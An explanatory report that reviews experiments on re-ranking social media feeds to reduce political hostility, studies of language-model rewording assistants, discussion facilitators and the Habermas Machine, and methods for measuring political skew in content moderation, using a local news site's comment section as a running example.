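A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. Such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the researchers changed their feeds.

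The researchers ran two parallel experiments. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen half. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds. The changes ran for a week, after three days of normal use. As noted earlier, people who saw less hostility felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt about 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers found no difference in these effects between Democrats and Republicans.

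The two shifts are about the same size, even though one group saw 91% less hostile content than its control group and the other saw only 23% more. Adding hostility may therefore matter more than removing it, or the estimates may be too imprecise to show how the effect depends on the amount of hostile content.

Participants also answered questions inside the feed. Those who saw less hostility rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more rated it about 5 points higher. After the experiment, the groups no longer differed significantly in the emotions they reported for the past week. The warmth towards the other party persisted the day after the experiment ended, but nobody measured it after that.

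The extension caused no significant change in how long people spent on X or how often they liked or reposted. Participants were mostly Democrats (66%) and used X on a computer. Their feeds had at least 5% political content, so people who rarely see politics might react less.

### Five rankings for six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* applied the method to Facebook and Reddit as well as X, and ran for much longer, from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of five rankings or to a control group that kept each platform's own order. They chose two of the rankings themselves, both based on Jigsaw's attributes, and selected the other three through a competition.

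Their polarisation index combined the gap in warmth towards the two parties with how comfortable people were having friends from each. The table gives the change in this index, measured in standard deviations, and a negative number means less polarisation. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Ranking | What it did to the feed | Change in polarisation | Range |
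|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 | −0.077 to −0.011 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Raised posts and comments with constructive attributes and lowered toxic or outraged ones | −0.042 | −0.075 to −0.009 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.057 to 0.017 |
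| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments with constructive attributes | −0.015 | −0.052 to 0.022 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a model predicted both parties would value | −0.011 | −0.046 to 0.024 |
| All five together | | −0.027 | −0.051 to −0.003 |

The pooled fall of 0.027 standard deviations included a drop of about 1.5 points in the thermometer gap, from an average of about 40. Affective polarisation in the United States has risen by about 0.6 points a year over four decades, so the 1.5-point drop equals roughly two and a half years of that increase.

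The two Jigsaw rankings come closest to what the news site's editors might try. Uprank Bridging scored each item by the plain average of six attributes. The researchers left out nuance because its classifier mostly detected long comments. The other version subtracted two penalties:

score = average of six good qualities − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

"Persuasion" covers fearmongering, stereotyping and a blend of scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. "Toxicity" averages four scores, including those for insults and threats. Suppose the dialysis comment scores 0.38 for good qualities (mainly for its personal story), 0.27 for persuasion and 0.25 for toxicity. The penalties would cut its score from 0.38 to 0.12. The polite comment that thanks everyone for sharing would keep nearly all of its score of 0.49.

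The ranking with penalties had a significant effect on polarisation, while the one using constructive attributes alone did not. However, the difference between the two rankings was not statistically significant, and their ranges overlap across most of their length. The penalties may have helped, or the two rankings may work equally well and differ here by chance. Together, the two rankings reduced polarisation by 0.029 standard deviations, which just missed significance at the usual 5% level. Add News reduced polarisation without pushing anything out of the feed, so penalties aren't the only way to reduce it.

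### Time on the platforms and what it felt like

The researchers also measured active time and asked people whether, on each platform, they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been affected negatively, or seen something bad for the world. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Reported experience (standard deviations) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
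|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| All five together | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

These amounts are small, but participants averaged only about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit in the browsers the researchers could track. An extra 0.32 minutes on X is an increase of about 11%. The researchers take this as evidence that a platform's ranking is not always the best available for its business. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it doesn't know why X differed from the other two.

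The pooled figures for time warrant caution because they are almost identical to the paper's separate figures for the two Jigsaw rankings combined, although the other three rankings had different effects. On X, the pooled figure is an increase of 0.32 minutes, but a simple average of the five rankings gives an increase of 0.13. The statistical model may explain the difference, because in it the control group has the same start date as the two Jigsaw rankings, which began a month before the others. The rows for individual rankings are a better guide, and they show that Diverse Approval reduced time on X by about a sixth.

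People reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The researchers suggest that people often find news unpleasant, along with content that contradicts their beliefs. Add News reduced polarisation the most but also worsened people's experience the most, so a platform that judged rankings by user satisfaction would probably reject it.

### How firm the result is

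The researchers preregistered ten main outcomes, meaning that they published the list in advance and could not later report only the favourable ones. But testing more outcomes raises the chance that one will look significant by luck. With ten independent outcomes and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The simplest correction is to test each outcome at the 0.5% level.

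The worsening of people's experience would pass that test, but the fall in polarisation would not, because a fall this large would occur about 2% of the time if the rankings had no effect. The correction may be too strict for polarisation, since four of the five rankings were designed to reduce it. Even so, the evidence that the rankings made social media slightly less pleasant is stronger than the evidence that they made people less polarised.

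The 1.5-point figure is less certain than the index. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 0.1. The researchers call it similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but their experiment measured only warmth towards the other party. In the longer experiment, people also felt less warmly towards their own party, which seems to account for about half of the change in the gap. Warmth towards the other party may therefore have risen by only about 0.7 points, a third of the earlier result.

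Pooling the five rankings made it easier to detect a small effect, but the pooled result only shows whether changes designed by informed researchers can reduce polarisation on average. A site can't use it to predict the effect of any one ranking.

The participants were also an unusual group. More than 250,000 people started the screening survey, 17,095 installed the extension, and 9,386 of those kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. This selection limits who the results apply to, but it doesn't bias the comparison between rankings. Every feed stayed unchanged for the first two weeks, so nobody could have left in the first week because of a ranking. All participants did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, and 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Polarisation fell by similar amounts among Democrats and Republicans, so the political imbalance probably matters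 little for that result, but experience worsened mainly among Democrats.

Many participants hardly used X. Among those who hadn't used it at all in the two weeks before the experiment, polarisation fell by only 0.015 standard deviations, which was not significant. When the researchers also included light users of X, the fall returned to 0.027. It is therefore hard to tell whether the rankings work mainly through X or the smaller sample gave a less precise estimate.

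Jigsaw helped to pay for the two rankings that use its classifiers, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper. Preregistration gives some protection against bias, and the paper reports that constructive attributes alone had no significant effect. The ranking with the largest fall in polarisation didn't use Jigsaw's classifiers. Still, a team with no stake in the classifiers should repeat the comparison.

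### What might happen on a whole platform

The researchers expect a larger effect if a platform adopted these rankings for everyone. The platform could also change feeds on phones, where most social media use happens. Earlier research suggests that less polarised people share less polarising material, so each person's friends would benefit too. If calm posts reached more people, journalists and politicians might write more of them.

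These are reasonable predictions, but the experiment couldn't test any of them. The last two depend on many people's feeds changing at once, and Piccardi and colleagues say a browser extension cannot run experiments of that kind. Platforms' own tests may not settle the question either. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) describes long-running experiments in which several platforms gave some users a feed sorted mostly by time. These users spent less time on the platforms for months or years, but the experiments measured only the viewers, not their friends or the people who wrote the posts.

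Writers could also weaken the effect by imitating the qualities that a ranking rewards. Nobody had a reason to do so during the experiment, because almost no readers saw feeds ranked this way.

The team's announcement describes the effects of an algorithmic change as permanent and "potentially compounding". The final survey took place after three to four months, while the rankings were still running. It shows that an effect can outlast the novelty of a new feed, but not that the effect grows or what happens after the re-ranking stops. If effects compounded strongly, months of re-ranking should have moved people much further than one week did in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, although the rankings were too different for a fair comparison.

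Small effects could still be worth having if they last. A review cited by the researchers found that efforts to reduce polarisation lower it by an average of 5.4 points. However, most of these efforts are single events, such as watching a video or talking to someone, and the review raised serious doubts about how long their effects last.

Some members of the team are now building the rankings into feeds that Bluesky users can choose. People who choose a calmer feed probably differ from those who don't, so a fair test would still need random assignment.

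### The Facebook and Instagram experiments

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta on much larger experiments with its own feeds. For some users, they ordered posts chronologically, removed reshared posts, reduced content from like-minded sources, or removed political advertising. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation.

Two computer scientists disagree about how to reconcile this with the later results. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025), Daniel Gayo Avello says that Piccardi and colleagues appear to contradict research that had the platform's approval. Walter Quattrociocchi sees less of a conflict. He argues that changing which side's posts people see often has little effect, while changing how much animosity they see has a measurable one.

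Quattrociocchi's explanation fits the evidence better. A chronological feed can contain just as many insults as one ranked by Facebook, and a post from the other party can be a thoughtful argument or a taunt. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* also cites a 2026 study by Gauthier and colleagues that switched people on X between its usual feed and a chronological one. Affective polarisation did not change in that study either, so the difference in results seems to depend more on what researchers changed than on which company was involved.

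Another objection, from the political scientist Kevin Munger, was that the Meta experiments were already 32 months old when the results appeared. Because platforms keep changing, the same objection now applies to the browser experiments, which altered feeds as they were in 2024.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

Bluesky lets outsiders build complete feeds, so researchers don't need an extension to rearrange an existing one. Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) used this to run an eight-week experiment around the 2024 US election, reported in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. Nature reviewed their plan before they had results, which made it harder to change the question afterwards.

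The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,000 Democrats and Republicans one of three feeds. One ranked posts by how likely each person was to engage with them, as large platforms do. Another showed the newest posts first. The researchers designed the third, called "diversified extremity", to reduce the influence of a small number of extreme users.

According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content the most, by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. It also made people think their network was more hostile to the other party, but it did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared.

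Compared with the engagement feed, the new feed contained less toxicity and outrage, and its users judged more accurately how acceptable others found toxic posts and enjoyed Bluesky more after the election. The chronological feed also gave people a good experience with less contentious content, so showing the newest posts first may bring some of the same benefits.

The university's accounts disagree about how users of the engagement feed misjudged others' views of toxic posts. Northwestern quotes Brady as saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found these posts. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) says the opposite, that users underestimated others' tolerance of toxicity. Both accounts describe the result as a surprise, which fits Kellogg's version better. Brady suggests that people who see toxic posts also see others objecting to them, and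 conclude that the network disapproves.

It is also unclear which part of the new feed was responsible. Brady told Kellogg Insight that the team was "not making any kind of top-down decision about content itself" and had only made the loudest accounts less prominent. But according to the study's supplement, the feed also used Jigsaw's classifiers to penalise toxic posts and promote constructive ones, and limited people who posted more than five times in 24 hours. A site that adopted only the limit on frequent posters might therefore get a different result.

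Brady also says that the new feed didn't bore people into leaving. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because participants had to log in twice a day and post, like or share at least three times a week. Anyone who found the feed dull could not stop using it without breaking the study's rules.

### Whether warmer feelings mean better discussion

Affective polarisation has advantages as a target. Researchers can compare a new ranking's effect on it with long-term trends, and it can fall without anyone changing their views on policy. A ranking that made people despise each other more would be hard to call constructive, even if it had other benefits.

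But a smaller gap isn't always an improvement. Suppose a reader rates their own party at 80 degrees and the other at 30. If those ratings fall to 60 and 20, the gap shrinks from 50 to 40, although the reader now thinks worse of both parties. Researchers should therefore report feelings towards each party separately, particularly since participants in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* seem to have become less warm towards their own party.

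People may also feel warmer because they have learned less. On the news site, someone who voted to close the clinic might like its supporters better after a ranking has hidden the dialysis comment. The voter's thermometer score would rise, even though the voter never learned what harm the closure does and the commenter lost a reader. The penalty for moral outrage makes this more likely, because it applies to justified anger as well as to anger whipped up for attention.

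Warmer feelings toward the other party may not bring the wider benefits people hope for. Some research links affective polarisation to weaker support for democratic norms and to political violence, but *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* acknowledges other scholars who find limited evidence for this. The rankings it tested reduced the polarisation index but did not significantly change empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence. They also didn't improve news knowledge, even among people whose feeds contained added news. General trust in other people rose slightly, by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, though this was a secondary outcome.

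Other measures come closer to what happens in a discussion. The Bluesky experiment tested whether people judged their network accurately. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes a 2026 experiment that evaluated rankings by the beliefs people formed. Gayo Avello suggests measuring participation and the quality of democratic discourse. The news site's editors could check whether readers on both sides keep commenting, answer each other's arguments, and can describe the other side's reasons in terms that side would accept.

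*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* may partly answer this. It collected 1.2 million posts and comments that participants wrote, but the team has not yet analysed the text. If people whose feeds became less hostile also wrote better replies, that would be more direct evidence of constructive discussion than a change of a point or two on a feeling thermometer.

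## Language models that take part in the conversation

A ranking can only choose among comments that people have already written, but a language model can also write new text. Researchers have tested models that suggest rewordings to people about to post, facilitate group discussions, or draft statements for a group to accept. On the news site, a model could offer to soften the dialysis comment, ask whether anyone in the thread has considered a mobile clinic, or describe the closure in a paragraph that both sides might endorse.

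### Suggesting a rewording

Suppose the writer of the dialysis comment presses "post". Before anything appears, the site offers three alternatives:

| Technique | Suggested text |
|---|---|
| Restate the other person's point | "You're saying the county can't afford the clinic. My mother now drives seventy minutes each way, three times a week." |
| Validate their right to hold it | "I can see you care about what the county spends. But my mother now drives seventy minutes each way." |
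| Be more polite | "Please think about what this vote means for patients. My mother now drives seventy minutes each way." |

The writer can post one of these, edit it, or keep the original.

Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, tested an AI assistant on 1,574 people in the United States. They paired people who wanted stricter gun laws with people who did not, and had each pair chat online about gun policy. In a random selection of pairs, one person received suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model. The suggestions appeared on every other turn, whatever the tone of the message, unlike warnings based on a toxicity score.

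Participants accepted two thirds of the 2,742 suggestions. Afterwards, all participants rated how much they had felt heard, understood and respected, which the researchers called conversation quality. Participants also answered questions about democratic reciprocity, the willingness to grant opponents the same right to express and argue for their views that people want for themselves.

The assistant mainly benefited the conversation partners of the people who used it. When it made at least one suggestion, these partners rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in comparable chats without an assistant, and scored 2.5 points higher on reciprocity. With four or more suggestions, they scored about 6 points higher on reciprocity. The people who received the suggestions did not rate the conversation any better, although their reciprocity rose by nearly as much as their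 partners'.

The 6-point figure is less certain because only 44% of participants were in chats that ran to full length. Argyle and colleagues compared them with people in equally long chats without an assistant. The comparison is fair only if the suggestions didn't affect who kept talking, but people irritated by them might have left early. The researchers' own checks supported the assumption that the suggestions had no such effect.

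Views on gun policy changed no more with the assistant than without it, as Argyle and colleagues had hoped. They wanted to improve conversations without steering anyone towards a position. When they contacted participants again almost three months later, they found no evidence that the other effects had lasted.

They also checked whether the rewordings changed what people were talking about, by sorting messages into topics such as background checks and school safety. The reworded messages were spread across these topics just as the originals were. But sorting by topic can miss changes in what a comment says about its topic. "Shame on you" and "Please think about what this vote means" are both about the clinic, but only the first makes an accusation, which the writer may consider the most important part of the comment.

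A sentence such as "I can see you care" is also informative only if the writer means it. Participants had one conversation each, but on a site where everyone knows software supplies these phrases, readers might stop taking them as a sign that anybody has listened.

### Speaking to the group

Suppose a dozen readers have spent an hour arguing about what the clinic costs. A facilitator program compares the thread with a list of arguments, finds one that nobody has raised, and posts: "Have you considered a mobile clinic? It could treat patients near their homes without the cost of a permanent building."

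Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, built one such program, ArgumentBot, for discussions of whether healthcare should use AI. They compiled its list of arguments from the answers of 66 experts in politics, academia and civil society. Two, five and eight minutes into a ten-minute discussion, a language model identified the missing arguments, and the bot posted one of them at random with a short explanation. The researchers had written these explanations in advance, so the model could not invent facts to support an argument.

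Vuk and colleagues ran two preregistered trials, with 1,786 and 2,611 people in groups of four or five. They varied whether the bot appeared to be an ordinary participant or a moderator and, in the second trial, whether its name identified it as an AI. The table shows the average number of distinct arguments in each group's discussion:

| How the bot appeared | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
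| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Participant | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Moderator | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| AI participant | not tested | 16.4 |
| AI moderator | not tested | 16.6 |

The bot increased the number of arguments per group by between one and two. It raised up to three itself, and an argument counted even if people only responded to it, so much of the gain may come from people answering the bot. That could still improve a thread where people keep repeating the same arguments about cost. When Vuk and colleagues counted the arguments each person used, the bot had a significant effect in both trials when it acted as a moderator, but only in the first when it acted as an ordinary participant.

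Identifying the bot as an AI made no statistically significant difference, but the trial can't rule out a moderate one. The range of arguments each person used rose by 0.23 standard deviations when the bot was labeled a moderator and by 0.15 when it was labeled an AI moderator, so the AI label may have reduced the effect by about a third or not at all. Both increases were significant, so a site can be open about its bot and still expect some benefit.

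The bot did not lead people to contribute more equally. In the second trial, people in most of the bot conditions felt that the discussion represented different views less well, and people in all of them felt that the opportunity to take part was less balanced. Three interruptions in ten minutes may have felt intrusive. Or the bot's questions may have made people notice how much their group had overlooked, in which case the lower ratings would be a sign that the bot was working.

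Whoever compiles the list also has considerable influence over what the bot argues. If eight of the ten arguments missing from the clinic thread favour closure, a bot that picks at random will argue for closure 80% of the time. Vuk and colleagues could consult dozens of experts about one topic, but two editors can't do that for every article.

### Knowing when to stay quiet

ArgumentBot sent its messages on a schedule, but a facilitator in an open thread has to judge when to speak, and language models seem to do this differently from people. In *To Facilitate or not to Facilitate*, Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026) asked ten computational social scientists and six open models to decide whether a facilitator should encourage good behaviour, discourage bad behaviour, or do nothing in each of 721 excerpts, usually six comments long.

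Most of the human judges usually chose to do nothing. Some favoured encouragement in roughly 20% to 30% of excerpts, and others in roughly 35% to 40%. The models intervened considerably more often, mostly to encourage. In 36 excerpts (5%), none of the human judges agreed with most models' verdict. The clearest of these cases were exchanges of stories or experiences, which the human judges tended to consider neutral and the models tended to treat as an opportunity for praise.

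The human judges had trained for the task but were not professional facilitators, and nobody tested whether their restraint led to better discussions. The models were small or medium-sized and are now dated.

In another test, Tsirmpas and colleagues had models predict when a real facilitator would speak next, and the results varied widely by model. OLMo 3 7B predicted an intervention almost every time, so it caught 99% of the real ones, but only 32% of the interventions it predicted were real. Qwen 2.5 32B caught about one in ten. A conventional classifier trained on past discussions caught 56%, and 40% of the interventions it predicted were real. It also has a threshold that can be adjusted to change how often it predicts an intervention. The news site's editors would need such a control, because a facilitator that spoke after every sixth comment there would post more than 16,000 messages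 a month.

Models also phrase their interventions differently from human facilitators. Khan, D'Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings*, compared what project managers said at 199 points in role-played meetings with what Llama 3.1 8B wrote when given the preceding conversation. The model's interventions averaged 38.5 words and the managers' averaged 23.5. The managers hedged about twice as often per word, while the model used 30 expressions of empathy and the managers used 3. Khan and colleagues warn against treating these counts as a ranking of quality.

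Results from live groups are more useful for judging quality. Khan and colleagues describe an experiment by Alsobay and colleagues that compared a GPT-4o facilitator with a human facilitator, a one-time prompt and no facilitation. The AI increased information sharing by drawing in the least engaged members, but neither the AI nor the human facilitator significantly changed the groups' final decisions. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) cites a study on a Stanford platform in which participants rated discussions with an automated facilitator about as highly as those led by people. A site that can't afford human facilitators may therefore lose little by using software, at least in organised discussions.

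### Drafting a statement for the group

The Habermas Machine, also from Google DeepMind, takes the opinions of several people and drafts a statement that all of them might endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it after Jürgen Habermas and tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. For each question, the process took about 15 minutes:

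1. Each member of the group, usually one of five, writes an opinion in private.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates.
4. Software combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes. The group sees the leading candidates and ranks them for real.
5. Each person writes a private critique of the winner.
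6. The system uses the critiques to draft new candidates and puts them through the same selection. The group ranks the best of these, then chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

Suppose the system has three candidates about the clinic: reopen it, keep it closed but pay for a shuttle, or keep it closed and cut taxes. It predicts these rankings for five readers:

| Readers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
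|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Reopen | Shuttle | Cut taxes |
| Two | Cut taxes | Shuttle | Reopen |
| One | Shuttle | Reopen | Cut taxes |

The shuttle beats each of the other candidates by three votes to two, although only one reader puts it first. The Schulze method, a voting rule, selects any candidate that wins all its head-to-head contests. It also keeps near-identical candidates from splitting the vote, which the developers wanted because a language model may write the same proposal five times in slightly different words.

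The writer of the dialysis comment might then object that a sick woman would still have to travel for more than two hours, even with a shuttle. A revised statement could read: "Most of us would accept a shuttle, but some of us think it is no substitute for a clinic nearby."

The researchers compared the machine with people by making one member of each of 75 groups the mediator. These mediators received training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers accounted for length. The human mediators were amateurs and had no critique round, so this result doesn't show that the machine can outperform a professional who talks to the group. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer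 and more informative, but not significantly fairer as summaries and no more likely to include the minority's view.

In three sets of groups, people preferred the statement revised using the critiques to the original 64% to 68% of the time. Another experiment tested whether people simply preferred the later statement. All participants wrote critiques, but the machine used them for only some of the new statements, and people ranked the statements that used critiques higher. A text analysis found that the minority, on average 29% of a group, had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

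People's own positions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group of five split three to two scores 20 and one split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. One person joining the majority adds 40 points, so the average gain is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions.

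Agreement did not rise among people who read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator. But those people never talked to each other, so the experiment doesn't show that the machine increases agreement more than ordinary conversation would. In an exploratory analysis, positions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from having a good mediator of any kind.

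The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who discussed nine questions over three weeks. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit didn't change. Tessler and colleagues found no evidence that bias in the machine's statements explained such shifts. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one had no expert testimony, and the machine doesn't check facts, so five people who share a false belief could get a well-written statement of it.

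### Whether agreement is the right goal

Tessler and colleagues wrote that Habermas expected agreement to emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, calls this a misunderstanding. On Palomo Hernández's reading, Habermas asks people to enter a discussion open to reaching agreement instead of trying to impose their view, and the discussion can still succeed if they end up disagreeing. In 2022, Habermas described consensus as "unattainable". Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, attributes the same point to Alessandro Volpe. Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* also raises concerns about the nature of the agreement and about moral inclusivity.

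Palomo Hernández also objects that participants write alone and never have to defend a view to one another. The machine uses their preferences as input, whereas deliberation is supposed to help people work out what they should prefer. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* similarly argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. The developers accept that private mediation may build less trust and empathy than meeting in person, but point out that it also frees people from worrying about how others will judge them.

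Palomo Hernández also objects that the machine's procedure can't end without an agreement. Its election always produces a winning statement, even if nobody likes it much. People in the trials could give that statement a low rating, but the machine couldn't report that the group had found no common ground.

Optimising for endorsement can also hide a conflict. Either of these statements could come out of the clinic discussion:

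> We want everyone in the county to get the care they need at a price taxpayers can afford.

> We agree that patients need a way to reach dialysis. We disagree about whether the county should pay to reopen the clinic.

Nearly everyone could endorse the first, but the county would learn nothing from it. The second would be more useful, though a reader who feels strongly about the clinic might rank it lower because it treats the question as open.

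The developers' 2026 paper answers part of this criticism, although they first presented it in April 2025 and it does not name Palomo Hernández or Volpe. Tessler and colleagues define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, which need not be what they personally believe. A statement can therefore say that the group "agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" and set the agenda for a later vote. The researchers also concede that optimising for endorsement in large groups might produce short, bland statements.

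This shows that the machine can describe a disagreement, but not that it will. It selects whatever it predicts people will rank highly, so the second clinic statement wins only if people prefer a candid statement to a comforting one. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts the machine with Polis, which avoids this problem by showing where groups of voters differ. But Polis's map of votes doesn't give a council a text to adopt.

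Zaghouani proposes keeping the drafted statement but changing what the system rewards. Every candidate would have to name the value conflicts that remain unresolved, and the system would choose between candidates by a combined score:

score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage measures how well a statement reflects each cluster of opinion, diversity does the same for minority clusters, and erasure measures how much important criticism the statement leaves out. Suppose the first clinic statement scores 0.9 for endorsement, 0.4 for coverage, 0.2 for diversity and 0.7 for erasure, and the second scores 0.7, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 on the same measures. If only endorsement counts, the first wins. If all four weights equal 1 and erasure is subtracted, the second wins by 2.0 to 0.8.

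The weights now determine how much disagreement has to appear in a statement. Zaghouani suggests that facilitators and participants' representatives agree on limits for these weights before the discussion starts. Nobody has tested the design yet, and it measures coverage by text similarity, which may not show whether a statement represents someone fairly. Zaghouani therefore also wants participants to be able to challenge any clause that misrepresents them.

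Disagreements are easier to lose in larger groups. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then merging the tables' statements in stages. Suppose 100 residents oppose a plan and one sits at each table. If every table's statement leaves out its only dissenter, the objection will never reach the later stages, even though a tenth of the residents share it. People could inspect the statements at every level, but they would have to know what to look for.

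### From recruited groups to an open forum

These experiments assigned people or groups at random, so they provide good evidence of what an AI participant does within an hour. They are weaker evidence about a comment section, where people come and go, remember old quarrels and write for an audience. Argyle and colleagues' participants each wrote to one stranger, and ArgumentBot's groups had ten minutes to discuss a subject chosen partly because people were still open to unfamiliar views. The developers of the Habermas Machine also removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments.

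The moderators Heitmayer interviewed worried most about people who act in bad faith. A short conversation between recruited strangers can't show how an AI would handle them. Someone who enjoys provoking others could ignore every suggested rewording, or use a polite one to keep provoking people.

The Habermas Machine depends most on controlled conditions. It gives each participant an equal vote, but a forum has no fixed membership, so a person with twenty accounts would get twenty votes. People could also exaggerate their opinions to shift the statement towards their side. Tessler and colleagues say the system relies on participants being sincere, and leave open whether people would take part in good faith if a real political decision depended on the result. The news site's editors could reasonably try it with a group of invited residents before a council vote, but not in the comments under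 an article.

Rewording suggestions are easier to transfer because Argyle and colleagues tested them on real opponents discussing a divisive subject, and because each writer can decline them. But the writers in that experiment saw only a few suggestions. A regular commenter could see hundreds in a year and begin to dismiss them without reading them.

The editors could test the assistant or a facilitator by turning it on for a random half of their articles. They would have to randomise by article instead of by reader, because everyone in a thread sees the same comments. After several months, they could compare the two halves on how often readers answered someone on the other side, whether those exchanges continued, and how many people came back after an argument.

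## Political skew: how it is measured and what causes it

Suppose readers who wanted the clinic closed count the comments the news site's filter has hidden and find more of their own than their opponents'. They have found a political skew, which is a systematic difference in how a system treats content from different political sides, but they can't determine its cause from the count alone.

A complaint of political bias can mean any of these things:

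- The system flags one side more often.
- The system makes more mistakes at one side's expense.
- The rule itself favours one side, even when the system applies it correctly.

People often offer evidence of unequal flagging as proof of unequal mistakes or an unfair rule, and it proves neither.

### The same gap from different causes

Suppose each side writes 10,000 posts. In one scenario, 4% of side A's posts and 2% of side B's break the rule. For both sides, the filter catches 80% of breaches and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable posts. In the other scenario, 2% of each side's posts break the rule, but the filter wrongly flags 2.6% of side A's acceptable posts and 1% of side B's.

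| | Breaches | Breaches caught | Acceptable posts wrongly flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different conduct, side A | 400 | 320 | 96 | 416 |
| Different conduct, side B | 200 | 160 | 98 | 258 |
| Different errors, side A | 200 | 160 | 255 | 415 |
| Different errors, side B | 200 | 160 | 98 | 258 |

The scenarios can't be told apart from the totals alone, and the share of flags that are wrong can also mislead. When only conduct differs, 38% of flags against side B are wrong, compared with 23% against side A, although the filter has the same error rates for both. This gap comes entirely from side B's lower base rate of violations, though side B could cite it to complain that its removals are more often unjust.

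A filter can also flag equal numbers of posts from two sides while treating them unequally. If side A broke the rule in 4% of its posts and the filter caught only 40% of those breaches, it would flag 256 of side A's posts, almost the same number as for side B, but it would leave up 240 of side A's breaches and only 40 of side B's.

None of these figures measures skew in the rule itself. Suppose each side posts 200 insults, with side A calling its opponents "heartless" and side B calling them "freeloaders". If the rule lists "heartless" as an insult but not "freeloader", a filter that applies the rule without error will remove all 200 of side A's posts and none of side B's.

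### Suspensions after the 2020 election

Conservatives in the United States have long accused social media companies of bias against them, and Twitter's raw suspension rates seem to support the charge. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studied 9,000 Twitter accounts that were active during the 2020 election. Half had posted a hashtag supporting Donald Trump and half one supporting Joe Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group (Mosleh, 2024, *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*).

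The researchers then examined the links these accounts had shared in the month before the election. They chose 60 news sites from three categories (mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news), and eight professional fact-checkers rated how trustworthy each site was. The Trump group had shared about four times as many links to sites rated as low-quality.

Because fact-checkers may lean left, Mosleh and colleagues also used ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people. *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* shows how to balance such ratings by averaging the answers within each party and then averaging the two results. If 70 Democrats give a site 2 out of 5 and 30 Republicans give it 4, the plain average is 2.6 but the balanced rating is 3. The balanced ratings again produced a roughly fourfold difference. Even with ratings from Republicans alone,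 the pro-Trump accounts had shared far more links to low-quality sites.

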